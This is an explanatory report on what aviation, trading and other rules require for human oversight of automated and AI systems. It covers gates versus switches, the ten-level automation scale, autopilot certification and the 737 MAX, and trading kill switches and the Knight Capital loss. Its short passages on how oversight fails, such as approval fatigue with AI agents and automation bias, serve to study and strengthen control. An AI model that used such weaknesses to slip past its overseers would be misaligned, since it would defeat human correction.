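# Human oversight of AI in law: what aviation, medicine, sentencing, weapons, trading, hiring and credit rules require

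## What do the different levels of human oversight mean?

Human oversight of an automated system is the legal duty to give a person the information, competence, authority and time to supervise the system and correct it. Legislatures, regulators and courts in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have developed versions of this duty for autopilots, trading programs, weapons and medical software, and for the systems that help judges, banks and employers decide about individuals. Some versions require a person's approval before anything happens. Others let the machine run while a person watches and can stop it. Where events move faster than anyone can react, people exercise control beforehand by setting thresholds, permitted conditions or automatic cut-offs.

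Engineers and lawyers call a system "human in the loop" if it waits for a person's approval and "human on the loop" if it runs while a person watches. They use the terms inconsistently, partly because "human in the loop" has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three fields: aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorizes consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses can serve as training data. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) notes that the term now covers both an annotator who labels the examples a learning system is least certain about and a manager who could in theory overrule an algorithm's hiring recommendation. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) instead defines the terms by risk, with "in the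 loop" for high- or medium-risk systems and "on the loop" for low-risk ones, so the label doesn't show what happens if the human does nothing. It also adds "human in command" for ultimate authority over a system's objectives.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux, who work at a German AI research centre and the Oxford Internet Institute, distinguish between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. A person is in the loop, acting as a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, acting as a switch, if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. A reviewer who must approve each decision is therefore in the loop, while one who can only veto decisions is on it, although both can look the same on a screen that shows one reviewer one case and one button.

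If a bank employee must approve each loan refusal before the bank sends it (a gate), the refusals wait when that employee is ill. If the employee only has the power to step in and stop a refusal (a switch), the bank still sends the letters that day without review, and nobody outside the bank can tell.

The definitions have some consequences that look odd. A compulsory signature counts as a gate however routine it has become, because the output has no force without it. A supervisor who watches closely but lets everything pass has no causal effect on any decision. Baum and Laux still consider the watching useful, because the supervisor would have vetoed a faulty output, and being ready to do so is much of good supervision.

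Their claim that oversight in the proper sense always takes the form of a switch is more contentious. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared to monitor a process and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. By this definition, someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them is in the loop but oversees nothing. That is plainly right, but whether a conscientious approver also counts as an overseer is partly a matter of definition, and they acknowledge that legal writing in the EU often equates oversight with a human's presence in the chain of decision. They also concede that the person at the gate is sometimes the only plausible overseer. In that case they propose another layer, in which someone independent of the front line reviews patterns across many decisions.

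### The ten-level scale

Engineers have a finer scale, with ten levels, that researchers still cite. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced it in a study of how operators control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
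|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking it up or not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approving |
| 6 | Acts once a limited time has run out | Vetoing within that time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Responding afterwards |
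| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | Asking, then responding |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program so determines | Responding to whatever it reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts regardless of the person | Nothing during operation |

At level 5, the computer acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a person stops it within a set time. Baum and Laux object that, on the scale, this change of kind looks like just another change of degree. From level 7 up, the person generally has no chance to stop a given decision, because they learn of it afterwards or never.

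A rule can refer to such a scale directly. *Automation*, a chapter in a 2003 design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, contains much the same list and recommends that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred option for tasks of greater uncertainty and risk. This is level 4, the last level before the computer carries out any action.

The scale has many critics, including one of its inventors. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected, and in 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged the levels unproductive as a scientific basis for planning. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) collects these criticisms and adds a deeper one. A single line from human control to automation implies that more of one means less of the other, but a surgical robot can automate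 a great deal and still give the surgeon finer control. This is a serious objection to using the scale to design systems. It matters less when using the scale to read rules, because a lawyer then mainly needs to know whether the machine waits for a human before acting.

Newer scales contain the same break, though it can be harder to spot. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses a five-level scale by Feng and colleagues to grade AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. At the "approver" level, the agent consults its user only when it needs approval in specified risky situations. The listed actions therefore have a gate, while all others have at most a switch.

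### One car, several kinds of control

A level of oversight therefore applies to a particular decision, and a single machine may operate at several levels. Baum and Laux illustrate this with a self-driving car. The car cannot change lanes until the driver confirms, so for lane changes the driver is a gate. It picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so for routing the driver is a switch. If a child runs into the road, the car finishes braking before the driver could correct it, so a legal power to override would change nothing. But a human still has some control over the braking if somebody can adjust the system's sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand, perhaps within a range set by law.

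Baum and Laux also classify human control by its timing because of the braking case. In simultaneous oversight, a person can step in before a decision takes effect. In delayed oversight, a person reads the logs daily or audits them weekly and can change how the system behaves in future, but the decisions already made stand. In anticipatory oversight, people set limits in advance.

Elapsed time is a poor guide to the level of oversight, because what matters is whether a reviewer can still stop the decision. A bank that holds its loan refusals overnight for review has simultaneous oversight. A bank that sends each refusal within seconds and audits a batch on Friday does not, because the letters have already gone out by the time anyone reviews them.

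Baum and Laux count limits set in advance as human control, rather than just design, only if the limits concern a live process in a specific setting and, above all, somebody can see how the system behaved and revise them. Without these conditions, every design choice would count, since each one constrains what a machine does later. A car's braking threshold is a weak form of human control if the operator reviews it after every incident, but it is just design if nobody can revisit it during the car's working life.

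Regulators tend to prefer simultaneous oversight. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential because an operator can still intervene before harm occurs. But Shneiderman lists airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers as devices that leave no time for anyone to intervene, so their safety has to come from careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. Even the FAA standard, which insists on keeping the user in command, makes an exception for speed. Under the standard, automation should not be able to veto the user's actions and leave the user no means of override unless the user would not have enough time to decide.

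### Whom the law binds

A lawmaker who has settled on a gate, a switch or a limit still has to decide whom to bind.

One option is to require the designer to make control possible. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the body that puts a system on the market, to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The Act subjects high-risk systems to its strictest requirements short of a ban, because of their use or the product they belong to. A designer might have to supply features like those in the FAA standard, whose minimum requirements include keeping users informed of the system's mode and intent, alerting them to failures and allowing manual override.

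The law may also require the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer", in the AI Act) to staff the controls, since a stop button is little use if nobody is on shift to press it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) sets out what those staff should have: written authority to override, the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, a maximum workload per shift and freedom from other tasks during review. The checklist is a non-binding self-assessment tool, but it gives a fair idea of what a serious employer would have to provide.

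Even expert supervision can be worthless if the supervisors lack authority. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardize school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

The AI Act's duties on providers and deployers of high-risk systems do not apply yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amendment moved the date for stand-alone high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

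Lawmakers can also give the affected person a right to a human review. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, is a rule of this kind. It restricts solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person without meaningful human involvement. Such a right can lead to the review of a bad decision that no inspector would have found. But somebody has to invoke it, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) points out that people may not know a machine has made a decision about them.

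These forms of oversight can coexist, and an organisation can comply with one while failing another. For example, an employee may have a well-designed override button but too little time to judge when to use it, because there are four hundred cases to clear by evening.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem the machine failed to flag, and errors of commission, when a person accepts the machine's answer without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

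Automation bias can make an approval gate ineffective even when it formally remains in place. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS argues, the process is in effect automated. Its example is a tool that Durham police introduced in 2017 to score suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the score. That pattern alone doesn't prove bias, since officers might also have followed a good tool's score after careful thought. Distinguishing the two requires experiments in which the machine is known to be wrong.

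Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents face repeated requests for permission and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Adding more approval steps as a precaution may therefore reduce the scrutiny each one receives.

### Three questions for any rule

Rules about autopilots and rules about loans share few terms, but the same three questions apply to both. What level of control does the rule require, and over which decision? How much time does the person have before the machine's output takes effect? Who is accountable for the result: the designer, the organisation that uses the system, or the individual operating it?

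The answers should be consistent with each other, but they aren't always. The FAA standard keeps the user in command partly because it holds the user ultimately responsible for the task. That is reasonable for a pilot with minutes to think, but much harder to defend for a driver whose car has already braked. Kandikatla and Radeljić relay a similar warning from medicine, that clinicians whom a hospital places in the loop can become scapegoats when opaque software fails.

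## How must pilots supervise an autopilot?

An airliner's autopilot flies by default while the pilots watch and can take over, so the pilots are on the loop. In the United States, certification rules require manufacturers to build autopilots that a pilot can safely overrule. Operating rules, which apply to the airline and its crew, set how low they may use the autopilot, who must sit at the controls and who is responsible for the flight. US regulators have had technical standards for autopilots since 1947, according to the FAA's *Minimum Altitudes for Use of Autopilots* (2014).

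### Taking the aircraft back

The main certification rule is the US regulation 14 CFR 25.1329, *Flight guidance system*. It applies to large transport aeroplanes and covers the autopilot, which moves the flight controls, and the autothrust, which sets engine power. Each pilot must be able to quickly disengage the autopilot with a button on the control wheel and the autothrust with a button on the thrust levers. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), which describes one accepted way to comply, adds that pilots should be able to find the autopilot button without looking and press it without shifting their grip.

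A pilot can also push or pull against the autopilot, and the rule forbids any design in which this creates a hazard. Under the FAA's guidance, the autopilot should disengage when the force is clearly intentional, but not when someone bumps the control column while climbing into a seat. On some aircraft types, 25 pounds of force has proved a suitable threshold except during the approach. Manufacturers must also ensure that lighter, sustained pressure doesn't make the aircraft lurch when the autopilot disengages, which could happen if the autopilot has adjusted the trim to resist the pilot.

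In normal conditions, disengaging the autopilot must cause no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path. In rare conditions or after a failure, the rule allows a larger one, provided that the pilot can recover without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

To supervise an autopilot, pilots also need to know what it is doing. An autopilot has many modes, such as holding an altitude, climbing at a chosen rate or following a radio beam to the runway. The manufacturer must display the current mode, any mode waiting to take over and any change between them. The position of a selector switch doesn't count as a display, presumably because the autopilot may not be in the mode the pilot selected. According to the FAA guidance, service experience shows that pilots under heavy workload may miss a mode change on the screen, and manufacturers should add an alert where missing the change would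 be dangerous.

When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a visual and an audible warning distinct from every other cockpit warning, because a pilot has to take over at once. The guidance also asks for an earlier alert, nicknamed "bark before bite", when the aircraft is so far out of trim that disengagement could jolt it. This matters when there is ice on the wings, for example, because an autopilot can hold the aircraft steady while its handling gets worse, then disengage and leave the pilot with an aircraft that is hard to control.

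### How long the pilot has

The certification rule forbids hazardous deviations from the flight path even when the autopilot malfunctions, but it assumes that the pilot starts correcting the problem "within a reasonable period of time". The FAA's guidance gives this period in seconds.

The manufacturer tests a failure by introducing it in flight or in a simulator, under the least favourable combination of weight, balance, speed and thrust. The test pilot then waits before responding, to allow for the time a pilot would take to recognise the failure and then react. For a "hardover", a sudden failure that drives a control hard in one direction, the recognition time should normally be at least one second, and the manufacturer has to justify assuming less. Recognition has to come from the motion of the aircraft or an alert, not from the movement of the control wheel alone, since a pilot might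 not be looking at the wheel. The reaction time depends on the phase of flight.

| Phase of flight | Recognizing a sudden failure | Reacting | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent, holding | At least 1 second | 3 seconds | At least 4 seconds |
| Manoeuvring | At least 1 second | 1 second | At least 2 seconds |
| Approach | At least 1 second | 1 second | At least 2 seconds |
| Last part of landing, below about 80 feet | At least 1 second | None | At least 1 second |

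The FAA bases the differences on how attentive the pilot is likely to be. A pilot in cruise may be busy with something else, while a pilot on approach in cloud is presumably watching the instruments closely. The delay makes the test harder to pass, because a test pilot who knows that a failure is coming could otherwise react in much less than three seconds. But the manufacturer does not have to allow for a longer delay, so the test does not show what would happen if a real pilot took ten seconds.

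Slow failures don't fit the table. In a "slowover" the aircraft drifts gradually, and the pilot notices only when an instrument shows the deviation. According to the guidance, a sideways drift in cruise may go unnoticed for a significant period unless the aircraft has an alarm for excessive bank. Manufacturers therefore have to agree with the FAA on when a pilot would notice the drift.

### From seconds to feet

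The aircraft may be losing height during those seconds. In a simplified example, a failure accelerates it downward at half the force of gravity, and the pilot eventually pulls up equally hard. (The FAA's guidance treats about half a *g* as the most a pilot should use in such a recovery.) With a four-second delay, the aircraft falls about 260 feet, half before the pilot acts and half during the recovery. With a two-second delay, it falls only about 65 feet, because the loss grows with the square of the delay. In practice, manufacturers measure the loss in tests and publish it in the aircraft's flight manual.

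Airlines then have to keep the autopilot high enough to absorb this loss. The rule is 14 CFR 121.579, which belongs to the part of the Code of Federal Regulations entitled *Flight Operations*. En route, the crew may not use the autopilot below 500 feet above the terrain or below twice the certified height loss, whichever is higher:

minimum altitude = the larger of 500 feet and 2 × certified height loss

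The minimum altitude for using an autopilot is 500 feet or twice its certified altitude loss, whichever is higher. An autopilot with a certified loss of 150 feet has a minimum of 500 feet, because twice its loss is only 300 feet. With a certified loss of 400 feet, the minimum is 800 feet. The FAA can set a higher minimum.

Doubling the loss leaves an aircraft at exactly that minimum with as much height below it as it has just lost, but it doesn't double the time available to the pilot. In the simplified example above, a pilot who took 5.7 seconds instead of four would use up the entire margin.

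The margins are smaller near the runway because the pilot can see more. For example, suppose an autopilot has a certified loss of 60 feet on approach and is following both horizontal and vertical guidance. In poor weather, once the crew has the required view of the runway environment, they may leave it engaged down to 110 feet, which is the loss plus 50. In good visual conditions, they may leave it engaged down to 60 feet. The FAA justified the lower limit on the grounds that a pilot looking outside can spot a deviation immediately.

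The same 2014 rulemaking let airlines use newer autopilots at lower altitudes after take-off if the flight manual supports it. An advisory committee had told the FAA in the 1990s that using the autopilot sooner after take-off would make flying safer. On this view, some automation improves human oversight, because pilots who are not busy steering can pay more attention to everything else.

Automatic landing is exempt from the minimum altitudes. Those minimums give a pilot room to catch a failure, but no reasonable minimum could do that just above the runway, so safety has to come from the equipment. For flight in low visibility, manufacturers can install several redundant autopilot channels, which, according to FAA guidance, may eliminate a failure's effect on the flight path or reduce it to very little. If a failure causes no loss of height, doubling that loss gives a minimum of zero. The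 exemption covers only approved landing modes, and an airline needs specific FAA authorization to use them. People therefore control an automatic landing mostly by setting limits in advance, although the pilots can still use their disengagement buttons all the way down.

### What the Boeing 737 MAX did to the assumption

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people and discredited some assumptions about how pilots respond to failures. The software at fault, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), worked while the pilots were flying by hand and was not an autopilot. It moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The original version relied on a single sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

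Boeing's safety assessment nevertheless relied on the same kind of reasoning as the autopilot tests. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognize the problem and begin to counter it within about four seconds by pulling back on the column and trimming the nose up. If the stabilizer kept moving, they would follow a memorized procedure to cut power to its motor with two switches. Boeing therefore rated the failure in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

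The crews faced a much more confusing situation than the one Boeing had tested. In both accidents, a false sensor reading soon after take-off triggered the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, and alerts about unreliable airspeed and altitude, before MCAS began to push the nose down. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabilizer movement without the sensor fault behind it, so the test pilots never had to identify the stabilizer problem among other alarms. The Lion Air crew in Indonesia had no description of MCAS in their manuals. The captain countered it more than twenty times before handing over to the first officer, who could not control the aircraft. The Ethiopian Airlines crew did use the cut-out switches, but at high speed the air loads made the manual trim wheel too heavy to turn. When power returned to the stabilizer motor, MCAS pushed the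 nose down again.

On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew on the same aircraft met the same fault, worked out that cutting power to the motor stopped it, and completed the flight. Pilots could therefore respond as Boeing expected, but Boeing had assumed they reliably would, despite a warning in 2012. That year, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator session and judged the result catastrophic, according to the US House transportation committee's final report in 2020.

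If the FAA allowed pilots more seconds to react, that would help with some failures, but it wouldn't address much of what went wrong. The reaction time in a test starts once the pilot has recognized the failure, and the Lion Air crew got stuck on recognizing it. The US National Transportation Safety Board made this point in September 2019. It recommended that manufacturers assess the combined effect of all the alerts a failure can produce, and that the FAA work with human-factors specialists to develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. It also called for cockpit tools that help a crew work out which problem to deal with first.

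In November 2020 the FAA let the aircraft return to service with redesigned software. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once per high angle-of-attack event, and can't move the stabilizer further than pilots can counter with the control column alone. Pilots must also train for the failure in a simulator. A month later Congress barred the FAA from delegating certain certification findings to manufacturers until the agency has reviewed and validated the human-factors assumptions behind them.

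The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) acknowledges that traditional methods of assessing failures don't consider the range of pilot behaviour and performance. This admission is significant because a fixed reaction time is meant to represent that behaviour.

### When the pilot is supposed to obey

Pilots normally direct the automation, but a collision-avoidance system directs the pilots. If two aircraft get dangerously close, the system issues a "resolution advisory", an order to climb or descend, and regulators expect the crew to respond within about five seconds. The crew should follow the order even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

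The rule is strict because the units in the two aircraft coordinate their instructions, one to climb and the other to descend, and a pilot who improvises may undo that coordination. This happened over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in 2002. One crew followed its equipment's instruction to descend. The other crew also descended, because a controller had told it to, although its own equipment's instruction was to climb. The collision killed 71 people.

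In Baum and Laux's terms the pilot is a gate here, because on most aircraft nothing happens until a human moves the controls. Yet the pilot has much less room for judgment than when supervising an autopilot. Some Airbus aircraft can fly the manoeuvre automatically. On other aircraft, the pilot may have to overpower the autopilot to follow a resolution advisory, which the FAA guidance gives as an example of why a crew might suddenly push hard against the controls while the autopilot is engaged.

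When a collision is developing, the crew usually has worse information than the equipment and only seconds to use it, so obeying the equipment is not automation bias. The law can reasonably require compliance as long as someone has tested the equipment thoroughly beforehand.

The latest standard for this equipment, ACAS X, uses weighted risk models that engineers developed through machine learning, according to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. These models replace an algorithm that engineers designed around particular scenarios. Machine learning therefore shapes the commands that pilots have the least freedom to question, even though regulators approach it with great caution elsewhere in the cockpit.

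### Two pilots and one captain

US airlines must have at least two pilots on the flight deck, however much the aircraft's automation can do. The Code of Federal Regulations sets this minimum in 14 CFR 121.385 and designates one of the two as pilot in command, the captain. It also prohibits an airline from assigning one person to two licensed functions at the same time. The two-pilot wording was the same in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010).

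Several other rules are meant to ensure that the two pilots actually supervise the autopilot. Both must stay at their stations with seat belts fastened, except for operational duties, physiological needs and rest periods when a qualified relief pilot takes over. Since 2024 the Code of Federal Regulations has also required the pilot who isn't flying to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual. During taxi, take-off and landing, and in other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise, neither pilot may eat meals, make idle conversation or do anything else distracting. Pilots may not use personal phones or laptops during the flight, with narrow exceptions such as for operating the aircraft or dealing with an emergency.

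Aviation regulates an overseer's attention more closely than most other sectors do. The rules are based on the premise that a pilot's concentration runs out, so they remove competing tasks and require a second person in the cockpit to catch what the first one misses.

Manufacturers and some airlines have wanted to leave one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests. Researchers commissioned by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, concluded in 2025 that with today's cockpits nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots on duty. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become incapacitated without anybody noticing, and has no colleague to cross-check decisions. The resting pilot, if suddenly woken, needs time to become fully alert. Toilet breaks are also a problem. The study also looked at flights with only one pilot on board,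 where these difficulties are greater.

The finding concerns present-day cockpits, so better monitoring of pilots or more capable automation could change the answer. But the burden of proof is on those who want to remove the second pilot. That seems right, because a second pilot is most valuable in situations that no designer foresaw, which are hard to include in a safety case.

Several people may share supervision of the autopilot, but the captain is directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and has final authority over it under 14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. That authority includes the power to switch the automation off. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the captain may break the general flight rules to the extent necessary, and must explain the deviation in writing if the FAA asks.

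The captain shares responsibility for a flight with others. On scheduled domestic flights, the airline is responsible for operational control, and a dispatcher on the ground is jointly responsible with the captain for planning and releasing the flight. The manufacturer is responsible for the design. The FAA framework divides responsibility similarly. The manufacturer must build systems that perform their intended function, the pilot must use them safely in the conditions that arise on a particular flight, and the airline must support the pilot before and during it. The MAX accidents involved more than one of these responsibilities, because Boeing's design was safe only if pilots behaved as Boeing expected.

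### Software that learns

The 2025 framework is the FAA's first attempt to fit much more capable automation into this system. It offers terms and principles for discussion but creates no binding requirements. Its most useful idea is to classify individual tasks instead of labeling a whole aircraft "autonomous," which makes clear what the machine does and what the pilot still has to do.

The framework has four categories. "Assistive" automation helps with a task that the pilot performs. "Supervised" automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it and can take over, as with a conventional autopilot. "Alternative" automation needs no monitoring while it runs but may not work in all conditions, and the pilot performs the task when it can't. "Autonomous" automation performs the task without supervision, and the pilot has no means of doing the task, so the automation has to cope with every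 operating condition.

The change from supervised to alternative automation may be the hardest to regulate. A supervising pilot is meant to be paying attention when something goes wrong, but with alternative automation the pilot may legitimately be doing something else and then have to take over a task they rarely practise. The FAA acknowledges that pilots who routinely rely on automation may lose the skills they need without it. It also mentions future operations in which a group of people manages a larger group of aircraft, which would leave each person even less time.

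Conventional certification assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of a system, but developers of machine learning often can't. The FAA roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. This distinction also matters for supervision, because pilots can study how a fixed system behaves and train for its known failures, while an adaptive system might behave differently a month after they trained on it.

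The roadmap states that AI can have some control over a flight but is "not accountable for anything", and that the people who design and maintain it are accountable unless the law places that responsibility elsewhere. The FAA avoids words such as "teaming" and "assistant" because they encourage pilots to expect human behaviour from a machine and blur who is responsible. The roadmap also accepts that responsibility shifts from the operator to the designer as automation takes over human tasks. But 14 CFR 91.3 still makes the captain directly responsible for the whole operation. If a task becomes fully autonomous and the captain cannot intervene, the two positions will be hard to reconcile, and blame could fall on the nearest operator.

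EASA has gone further towards detailed requirements for AI, partly because the EU AI Act applies to aircraft only to a limited extent. Its scale for AI systems runs from level 0 to level 3. At level 1, the system assists a human. At level 2, human and machine work together, which EASA calls "human-AI teaming", a term the FAA tells designers to avoid. Level 3 is advanced automation, where a person steps in only when alerted, or not at all. As with the FAA's categories, what a developer must prove depends on how much the human can still do.

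In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for general specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, where human supervision is weakest. In June 2026 EASA also published a proposed Issue 03 of its AI guidance. The general specifications still have to become rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design or air traffic control. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that EASA was moving toward such rules, as developers demonstrated AI for cockpits, safety work and certification in Cologne. At that point, anyone designing a learned cockpit system for Europe still had to plan without final requirements.

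## Who supervises trading programs that act faster than people?

Certification tests give a pilot in cruise about four seconds to notice a failed autopilot and respond. A trading program can send thousands of orders in that time, so the main US and EU rules don't require a person to approve each one. Firms must have automatic controls that block faulty orders before they reach an exchange. People exercise most of their control by setting the limits in advance. A person on the loop also watches the trading as it happens and switches the program off if something goes wrong.

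Some firms make a trader authorize orders before they go out, but this doesn't exempt them from the rules. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines details of an order, such as its price, timing or quantity, with "limited or no human intervention". ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, says that trading still meets this definition when a trader approves the orders, because the computer has determined the details. A program that only points out an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided that no algorithm then carries out the trade.

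### The US market access rule

The main US rule is the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC introduced it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that give their customers direct access.

The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires controls that reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold. If a customer with a $10 million limit has already used $9.6 million, the broker's system must reject a further $500,000 order, even if the trade is a good one. The controls must also reject orders whose price or size is outside set parameters, and orders that look like duplicates.

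These financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Before the rule, some customers traded under a broker's identifier without going through the broker's own checks, so a customer's faulty program could cause losses that the broker had to cover. The rule lets a broker assign certain regulatory checks to a customer that is a registered broker-dealer and knows the ultimate client better, but the broker providing access remains responsible for the whole system.

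People supervise trading programs before and after the trade. The broker's surveillance staff must receive reports of executed trades immediately. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, this certification is based on periodic tests of the controls.

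The rule requires "appropriate" thresholds and "reasonably designed" controls but gives no figures. That makes sense when one broker serves pension funds and another trades thousands of times a second. But a broker can have every required control and still set the limits too high to stop anything.

### What EU law adds

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment markets, requires firms that use trading algorithms to have effective risk controls, including trading limits and safeguards against erroneous orders. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets out the details. The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU.

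Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading and check that it works properly with the exchange's systems. Someone designated by senior management must authorize the deployment. The firm must also set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the number of venues it uses, and the price, value and number of its orders. Each year the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

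During trading, automatic controls must block orders with unusual prices, values or sizes, and prevent the firm from sending too many messages. A throttle must also disable the trading system after a strategy has executed a set number of times. The system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on, so a person makes the decision to restart when there is time to think. A firm may submit a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk management function has verified the order and a designated person has authorized it.

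The trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor the trading in real time, and so must a risk control function that doesn't report to that trader and can challenge them. The monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Exchanges have the same limit for their own monitoring, according to the recitals of a companion regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The person who receives the alert must respond "in a timely manner", but the law sets no comparable deadline for that response.

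Firms must also be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". Compliance staff must have access to it or be in contact at all times with someone who does. To cancel only some orders, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from.

Cancelling orders doesn't reverse trades that have already gone through, and a faulty program may send new orders. Firms therefore need a separate way to shut the program down, and they must be able to do so without creating disorderly trading. An abrupt stop can itself cause harm, for example by leaving a firm with shares it has bought but not yet hedged.

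### Price bands and market-wide halts

Exchanges also limit everyone's orders. In the United States, price bands prevent trades in a share at prices too far from the share's average over the previous five minutes. Trading in all shares halts after a large fall in the S&P 500 index.

| US safeguard | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price band, larger companies | 5% above or below the recent average | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if quotes stay at the limit for 15 seconds |
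| Price band, most other companies | 10% above or below the recent average | The same |
| Market-wide halt, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% from the previous close | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide halt, level 2 | S&P 500 down 13% | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The bands in the table apply to shares priced above $3. They are wider for cheaper shares, and for shares of larger companies in the last 25 minutes of the day. Level 1 and level 2 halts don't apply from 3:25 p.m. until the market closes. Level 1 halts stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

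In the EU, trading venues must be able to halt or restrict trading when prices move sharply, but each venue sets its own thresholds.

A five-minute halt gives traders time to check whether any news is behind a price move, and gives a firm time to find out whether its own program caused it. But exchanges design these safeguards to protect the market, and a firm can still ruin itself without triggering them. A program that keeps buying slightly too high and selling slightly too low can lose a fortune while prices stay within a 5% band.

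### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

Knight had been updating its order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the market. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

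Power Peg originally stopped sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted filled shares and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders if activated, no matter how many shares it had already traded.

Knight's staff had their best chance to prevent the loss before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

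Before the market opened, Knight had also received customer orders for the opening auction that carried the reused flag. Those that went to the eighth server activated Power Peg. The defective code processed 212 customer orders in all, and the router sent millions of orders in response. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell.

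Spread evenly over 45 minutes, these totals give a sense of how much can happen while a person reacts.

| Time | Trades | Shares | Unwanted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,500 | 147,000 | $2.5 million |
| 4 seconds (a pilot's allowance in cruise) | 5,900 | 590,000 | $10 million |
| 5 seconds (the EU's alert deadline) | 7,400 | 740,000 | $12 million |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | 8.8 million | $148 million |

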